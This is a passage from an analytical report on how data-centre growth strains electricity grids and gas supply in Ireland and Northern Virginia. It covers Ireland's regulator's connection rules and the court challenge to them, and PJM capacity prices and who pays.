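On a windy night those farms would produce far more than the data centre used, and in a calm week almost nothing. The company could still comply, because it balances production and use over the year. The surplus wind power displaces gas elsewhere on the grid, so Friends of the Earth Ireland is too dismissive in calling this balancing "merely an accounting exercise". But when the network is too congested to carry the surplus, the operator has to cut wind farms' output, and Philip Lee lists this as a serious problem in Ireland.

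The six-year allowance matters more for emissions. If gas supplied all of the example centre's electricity in that time, at 0.45 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, it would cause about 2.4 million tonnes:

876,000 MWh × 6 × 0.45 = 2.4 million tonnes

At 80% renewables, the remaining fifth would cause about 79,000 tonnes of emissions a year. Emissions over the first six years would equal about 30 years of emissions at that rate. This is the worst case, because some developers will have renewable power ready sooner. Matt O'Neill of the Institute of International and European Affairs, a Dublin think tank, called the 80% target a step change in The Irish Times (2026), but conceded that the six years could involve significant use of fossil fuels.

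The CRU also dropped a proposal to require flexible demand, reasoning that a data centre's own generation would serve the same purpose. Unlike other large customers, centres that meet the generation requirement are exempt from emergency orders to cut demand. A reliable generator helps the grid as much as a customer who switches off, but it will usually burn gas.

If a plant performs poorly, the grid operator can reduce how much power the data centre may draw. Developers can win capacity payments for their plants for only one year at a time, which makes the plants harder to finance. Philip Lee expects these conditions together to push investment away from Dublin and perhaps make marginal projects unviable.

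None of this applies to most of the growth in EirGrid's forecast, because the companies behind it already have contracts. It is also unclear which rules apply to pending applications. Philip Lee says the 2021 rules still do, while William Fry's *CRU Publishes Long-Awaited Final Policy on Data Centre Connections* describes the decision as covering existing applications too.

The rules will matter more if developers build what they have in mind. Early findings from the grid and gas companies suggest that data centres could add 5.8 GW of demand in the medium term, nearly as much as Ireland's record peak. Running at 75% of that capacity, they would use 38 TWh a year, more than all of Ireland's metered electricity today. Friends of the Earth Ireland says instead that the added demand would nearly double national energy use. But expressions of interest are poor forecasts, as Alberta's 16 GW of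 requests showed.

### From the power lines to the gas pipes

Requiring data centres to provide their own power plants moves part of the strain from the electricity grid to the gas network. The regulator, the CRU, calculated that 17 planned data centres would need as much gas as six large gas-fired power stations, or 2.6 million homes. It warned that expansion on that scale would make it hard to find enough gas in extreme cold (The Irish Times, *Data centres in Ireland to get cut-price gas*, 2026).

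One answer is interruptible gas, which costs less because the supplier may cut it off in a shortage. The newspaper reported on 7 September that data centres would get such a deal. Three weeks later the CRU told a committee of the Dáil, the lower house of parliament, that it had ruled out reduced gas prices for data centres (Ní Aodha, 2026, *Reduced gas prices for data centres ruled out by energy regulator*). The two reports may be compatible, since a discount on the use of the pipelines is different from a discount on the gas.

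The committee also asked whether it was fair for households to pay twice as much per unit of electricity as data centres. A CRU commissioner encouraged customers to switch supplier where they could, which doesn't answer the question. Delivering a unit to a house through local wires costs more than delivering it to a large site on the high-voltage network, so the price gap doesn't prove a subsidy. Daly notes that Ireland has the highest pre-tax electricity prices in Europe and suspects that data centres contribute, but says no economist has shown that they do.

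Interruptible gas also conflicts with the purpose of the electricity policy. On a freezing, windless evening, homes need more gas for heating and the grid needs every power plant it has. If the gas network cut off the data centres then, their generators would stop just when the grid needed their power. The arrangement works only if the data centres keep another fuel on site, probably diesel, or shut down part of their computing. Diesel would be dirtier than gas, and cutting computing is the flexibility that the CRU decided not to require.

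### Wind power and a rising load

Daly's main argument is that data centres cancel the gains from renewables. Their electricity use has grown by more since 2017 than renewable generation has, so new wind farms have mostly met new demand instead of replacing gas. According to the CSO, data centres used 5,901 GWh more in 2025 than in 2017, an increase of more than three times their 2017 use.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the data centres. Technology companies have signed long contracts with wind and solar developers, and some of those projects might not exist otherwise. The December policy tries to make this link between data centres and new renewables compulsory. Daly would go further and allow new data centres only if they run on clean power around the clock. She also doubts the industry's assurance that hydrogen or biogas will eventually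 clean up the gas network, partly because the CO2 emitted in the meantime would remain in the air.

EirGrid's forecast of 14.6 TWh, or 31% of demand, in 2034 implies total demand of about 47 TWh, up from 33 TWh of metered use in 2025. Daly says wind supplies about 40% now, or 13 TWh, which leaves 20 TWh for gas and other sources. To keep that 20 TWh from rising, renewables would have to reach 27 TWh by 2034, about double today's output. Data centres would account for roughly half of the extra demand. If renewables supplied 80% of the larger total, the amount from gas and other sources could still fall by about half, so growth in data centres makes cutting gas use harder but not impossible.

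### The High Court challenge

Friends of the Irish Environment, Friends of the Earth Ireland and the legal charity ClientEarth asked the High Court to review the December policy, and the hearing began on 17 November 2026. They argue that it breaches Ireland's climate act and several European and international laws, including the EU's Energy Efficiency Directive. Their factual case rests on the six-year allowance and on the 80% rule's exclusion of backup generation, which ClientEarth's *Irish energy regulator sued over latest data centre decision* (2026) describes. This exclusion seems to be a real gap at the larger sites, where the plants have separate meters and sell to the market, so the gas they burn is not part of the data centre's own demand. However, some of that output would replace electricity from other gas plants, and only the rest would add to emissions.

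The CRU denies breaking the law. Its lawyers told the court that its primary role is to protect security of supply, according to The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026). The regulator had already said that the climate act gives it no new powers and that it could not lawfully cap data centres' emissions through connection rules. The dispute is largely about section 15 of the act, which William Fry describes as requiring the CRU to act consistently with national climate objectives. In a separate case about a wind farm in County Laois, the Supreme Court partly upheld a High Court ruling in favour of climate action. Lynn Boylan, a member of the European Parliament, then urged the CRU to start its data centre policy again, The Journal's *Energy regulator urged to scrap data centre policy* reported. But the court may treat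 the CRU's case differently, because a rule meant to prevent power shortages is not the same as a refusal to allow a wind farm.

The case prolongs the industry's wait, which began in 2021. Digital Infrastructure Ireland had welcomed the policy as a chance to restart building. Richard Murphy, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, described the policy in the firm's *New Irish data centres must generate power back into national grid* as a compromise that adds complexity but could also support large investments in renewables. A developer may need separate planning consents for the data centre, its power plant and its wind farms, and opponents can appeal against each.

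The High Court had apparently not ruled by early December 2026. If the environmental groups win, the CRU may have to rewrite the policy, and developers could wait even longer. Data centres that already hold contracts could keep expanding whichever way the court rules.

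## Who pays for Northern Virginia's new power supply, and what gets built

Data centres used about 26% of Virginia's electricity in 2024, a slightly larger share than in Ireland. Unlike Ireland, Virginia can draw on power plants in a dozen other states. This makes a shortage easier to cover but spreads the cost to people who live far from the data centres.

The 26% is an estimate by two Bank of Italy economists, Ferriani and Gazzani, in *Powering the digital economy*. They assumed that the computing equipment in the state's data centres ran at 70% of its capacity on average, and added 30% for cooling and other overheads. If the equipment ran at 60%, the share would be about 22%.

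It is also a statewide figure, and most of the data centres are in the north, near Washington DC. Suppose that northern Virginia accounted for 40% of the state's electricity use and 90% of its data centres' use. The local share would then be:

26% × 0.9 ÷ 0.4 = 59%

The two proportions are only illustrative, but the true local share must be well above 26%. Dominion Energy, the utility that serves most of the state, has also said that data centres account for about a quarter of its Virginia sales. Its territory stretches to Richmond and the coast, so that figure doesn't isolate the Northern Virginia cluster either.

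### Imports and their limits

Virginia is on the grid run by PJM, which serves 67 million people in all or part of 13 states and Washington DC. PJM is planning for a peak of about 166 GW in 2028/29. A new 1 GW data centre would add 0.6% to that peak, compared with 17% to Ireland's record peak.

Power lines limit how much this helps. In certain emergencies, Dominion's zone could not import enough capacity to meet its projected needs, according to PJM's *2028/2029 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026). This is partly because new transmission lines have been delayed. Northern Virginia would then be in much the same position as Dublin.

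Data centres can also strain a grid by suddenly disconnecting from it. On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a high-voltage line in the region. Automatic switches tried several times to restore the line, which caused six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds. The data centres' protective equipment counted the dips and, after three within a minute, moved the servers to backup power. About 1,500 MW of load left the grid almost at once, according to a review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards. Staff then had to reconnect the data centres to the grid by hand.

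The grid suddenly had too much power, which raised its frequency and voltage. Grid operators have long prepared for the opposite problem, a shortage caused by the sudden loss of a large power plant. The grid recovered, but 1,500 MW is a quarter of Ireland's record peak demand, and the cluster is still growing. *PJM capacity auction results compound ‘alarm bells’* (Howland, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale electricity markets, set deadlines for data centre reliability standards.

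### From a forecast to a household bill

Dominion and other utilities tell PJM how much new data centre load they expect. PJM adds it to its forecast of peak demand and works out how much generating capacity the region needs. It then holds a capacity auction, in which plant owners offer to be available in a future year. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and pays every accepted plant the same price. When the forecast is higher, PJM has to accept more expensive offers, which raises the price of all the capacity.

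For example, suppose that existing customers need 100 GW and the price is $100 per megawatt-day. They pay $10 million a day. A group of data centres then adds 2 GW and pushes the price to $150:

Data centres pay 2,000 MW × $150 = $0.3 million a day

Existing customers pay 100,000 MW × $150 = $15 million a day

The data centres have paid the full market price for their own capacity, yet everyone else pays $5 million a day more.

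Utilities pass these costs on in their rates. A household that draws 3 kW in the peak hours needs about 2.8 kW of capacity under PJM's current formula. That capacity costs about $30 a year at the 2024/25 price of $28.92 per megawatt-day, and about $332 a year, or $28 a month, at the latest price of $325 per megawatt-day.

Not every household pays that much. PJM (2026) notes that utilities with their own plants or long-term contracts are not exposed to the auction price. Dominion owns many power plants, so it earns money from the auction as well as spending it. Utilities that buy most of their power have less protection. FirstEnergy, which has customers in several PJM states, expected bills to rise by 11% to 20% from June 2025, according to the trade publication Utility Dive.

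### Record prices and a growing shortfall

PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) shows that the capacity price rose ninefold in a single auction and has stayed high since. The reserve margin is the capacity available beyond the forecast peak.

| Year of delivery | Price per megawatt-day | Reserve margin | Target margin | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | 20.4% | 17.7% | $2.2 billion |
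| 2025/26 | $269.92 | 18.5% | 17.8% | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (cap) | 18.9% | 18.6% | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (cap) | 14.9% | 20.0% | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) | 14.7% | 20.0% | $16.4 billion |

The latest auction, in July 2026, left PJM 6,831 MW short of its reliability requirement, which allows for one shortage in ten years. PJM will have less in reserve when plants break down or the weather is extreme, though blackouts aren't certain.

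PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, attributes $6.3 billion of the latest auction's cost, or 38%, to data centres. Across the last four auctions, it attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion total to them, Utility Dive reported. In the December 2025 auction, $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to data centres was for ones that developers had not yet built, according to Utility Dive. PJM has to buy capacity in advance, so some spending on unbuilt data centres is unavoidable. But if a developer cancels a project after the auction, other customers still pay the higher price.

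The cap hides part of the pressure on prices. PJM estimates that without it, the latest price would have been $554.72 and the total cost $13.3 billion higher, for only 77 MW of extra capacity. The estimate uses offers that owners made under the cap, and they might have offered differently without one. Even so, the cap has probably saved customers a lot of money in the short term without making the immediate shortage much worse.

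### Is the auction to blame?

The latest auction brought in only 525 MW of new power plants and upgrades to existing ones, even though a high price should encourage companies to build. In *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows* (Howland, 2026), Julia Hoos of the consultancy Aurora Energy says the system fails to bring new capacity online and warns of "an intervention doom loop".

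Timing is one reason. PJM normally holds an auction about three years before the plants have to be available, but it held this one only 23 months ahead. A developer who has to wait around five years for a gas turbine can't respond to the price in time. New Jersey's official inquiry, *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), also cites uncertainty about data centre demand and about PJM's plans to change the market. Investors have little reason to build a plant when the demand may not arrive and the rules may change. PJM acknowledges that a price cap can also reduce investment.

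Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, spent six months reconstructing the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, they estimate that the model's errors cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis sells its own energy model, so it gains if people distrust PJM's, but that doesn't make the estimate wrong.

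PJM's figures give the criticism some support. PJM changed how it rates power plants for the 2025/26 auction, when the price rose ninefold. Generators offered 18.6 GW more installed capacity than in the previous auction, largely because Dominion rejoined, but the capacity PJM credited to them fell by 9.2 GW. PJM also adjusted its requirement for the new ratings, so the fall doesn't prove that it created a shortage on paper. PJM also raised its target margin from 18.6% to 20% between the 2026/27 and 2027/28 auctions, which accounts for about a quarter of the present gap between the target and the actual margin. PJM may have good reasons for the higher target, but the change has made capacity look scarcer.

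Data centres added to the cost even if PJM's design did too. When supply barely exceeds demand, a small change in either changes the price a lot. Removing the data centres from the forecast would cut the cost by billions, and correcting the model might too. The two estimates overlap, so adding them would count some of the savings twice.

### What has reached electricity bills

Data centres also affect the wholesale price of electricity, which utilities pay on top of capacity. Mamkhezri and colleagues (2025) estimated that data centre expansion in Virginia between 2015 and 2024 caused wholesale prices to rise by about 7%, according to *On the predictability of the effects of data centers electricity demand shocks* (Crampes and Estache, 2026).

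A newer estimate for the north of the state is about twice as high. In *Processing Power*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) modelled the hourly output of individual power plants in 23 US regional markets that trade with one another over limited connections. They found that data centres had raised wholesale prices by 15.0% in northern Virginia by 2025, and by 6.9% nationally. The 7% and 15% estimates don't necessarily conflict, because the studies cover different areas and periods. Household bills would rise by less than either figure, because wholesale electricity is only part of a bill. If it made up 40%, a 15% increase in wholesale prices would add 6% to the bill.

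Kay and colleagues find that trade between regions spreads these increases to places with few data centres. This helps to explain why household prices in Virginia, despite its many data centres, rose less than in the average state between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025, according to USAFacts' *Are AI data centers driving up your electric bill?* (2026). Washington DC and New Jersey, which belong to the same grid, had the largest increases in the country. Other causes contributed, but PJM's capacity prices did raise bills in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. Comparing prices state by state therefore tends to understate data centres' effect, because part of it appears in a neighbouring state's bills.

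Virginians may pay more later for the plants and lines that Dominion builds. The Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission, the state legislature's audit body, found in 2024 that data centres had so far paid their share of costs, but that their growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical Dominion household's bill by 2040, before inflation. Dominion's latest long-term plan projects that bills could rise by more than $100 over 20 years, according to *Data center demand surges* (Locke, 2026). That is presumably a monthly increase from all causes, so it is not directly comparable with the commission's estimate.

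### Making data centres pay

From January 2027 Virginia will have a separate rate class for customers that need at least 25 MW. They must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and 60% of the generating capacity, even if they use less. Ohio and Oregon approved similar minimum payments earlier, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank. Virginia's October 2026 energy plan also calls for holding data centres responsible for the grid costs they add (Thrasher 2026, *Virginia energy plan targets rising power demand, affordability and data-center costs*).

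Minimum payments protect households if Dominion builds a substation for a data centre that never opens, but they don't stop a data centre's demand from raising the PJM price for everyone else, as in the 2 GW example.

The same problem undermines the technology companies' promises. In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House, promising to secure new generation for their data centres and to pay the full cost of the infrastructure upgrades. The pledge is not binding, and Joseph Bowring, president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that the companies cannot keep it under PJM's current rules. He wants data centres to contract for their own power plants, and PJM to hold a separate auction, with 15-year contracts, for those that can't. Crampes and Estache reach a similar conclusion from a theoretical model,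 in which existing customers lose at first and recover only if the new customer finances its own capacity and doesn't have too much bargaining power.

PJM has tried two other remedies. It planned a "backstop" purchase of about 6,800 MW to fill the shortfall, which Maryland's consumer advocate said could cost Maryland customers up to $562 million (Azhar (2026), in *Maryland Consumer Advocate Challenges PJM Plan to Buy Power*). FERC approved only part of the plan because of concerns about who would pay, and PJM had postponed the purchase by September (Howland (2026), in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). PJM also sought authority to curtail large customers that had not brought matching new generation. FERC rejected most of that proposal in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory (Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection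 plan*). Ireland's regulator could apply its own-generation rule nationwide, but in PJM authority is divided between FERC and the states.

Utilities then lowered their forecasts for large customers. Analysts at the bank Jefferies now think the backstop purchase could be as small as 630 MW, less than a tenth of the original target (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). This strengthens the suspicion that customers have been paying for speculative projects.

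The next regular auction is due on 9 December 2026. Consumer advocates from Maryland, Delaware, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Ohio have asked FERC to postpone it and order a separate auction for data centres. PJM's market monitor also wants a delay (Howland (2026), in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). PJM's board has refused, arguing that a late change would disrupt the market and that leaving out data centre demand could weaken reliability (Focal News (2026), in *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction*). The board has a point, since a separate auction can't supply power from plants that haven't been built, but it could stop the shortage from raising capacity prices for existing customers.

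### Dominion's gas plant and the clean-electricity law

Virginia's electricity demand could grow by 183% by 2040, compared with 15% without data centre growth, according to the American Action Forum. The legislature's audit commission concluded that building enough power plants and power lines for unrestrained growth would be very difficult, whether or not the state kept to its clean-electricity law, and that meeting even half of that demand would be difficult.

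Dominion has proposed a 3 GW gas plant to power data centres, Canary Media's *Virginia kept its climate law. Dominion sees a loophole* reported. If it ran at 60% of its capacity over the year, at 0.45 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, it would emit:

3,000 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.60 × 0.45 = 7.1 million tonnes a year

The utility is also adding solar farms, and its offshore wind project near Virginia Beach is designed to generate up to about 2.6 GW. If the turbines averaged 40% of their maximum output, they would produce 9.1 TWh a year, compared with 15.8 TWh from the gas plant.

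PJM's capacity market also favours gas because, like the Irish rules, it de-rates power plants. In the latest auction, gas provided 46% of the de-rated capacity, wind 2% and solar 1%.

The Virginia Clean Economy Act, passed in 2020, requires Dominion to supply carbon-free electricity by 2045. Wind and solar farms count towards that requirement. A gas plant would normally have to close by then, but the utility can ask regulators for an exemption if closing it would threaten reliability. The exemption becomes easier to justify as data centres add to demand.

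If the 3 GW plant opened in 2032, it would have 13 years before the deadline. Dominion would have to recover the plant's cost in about a third of its roughly 40-year design life, or persuade regulators to let it run longer. The 14-year contracts in the new rate class would cover roughly the period before the deadline, but not the decades after it if the data centres left and the plant stayed open.
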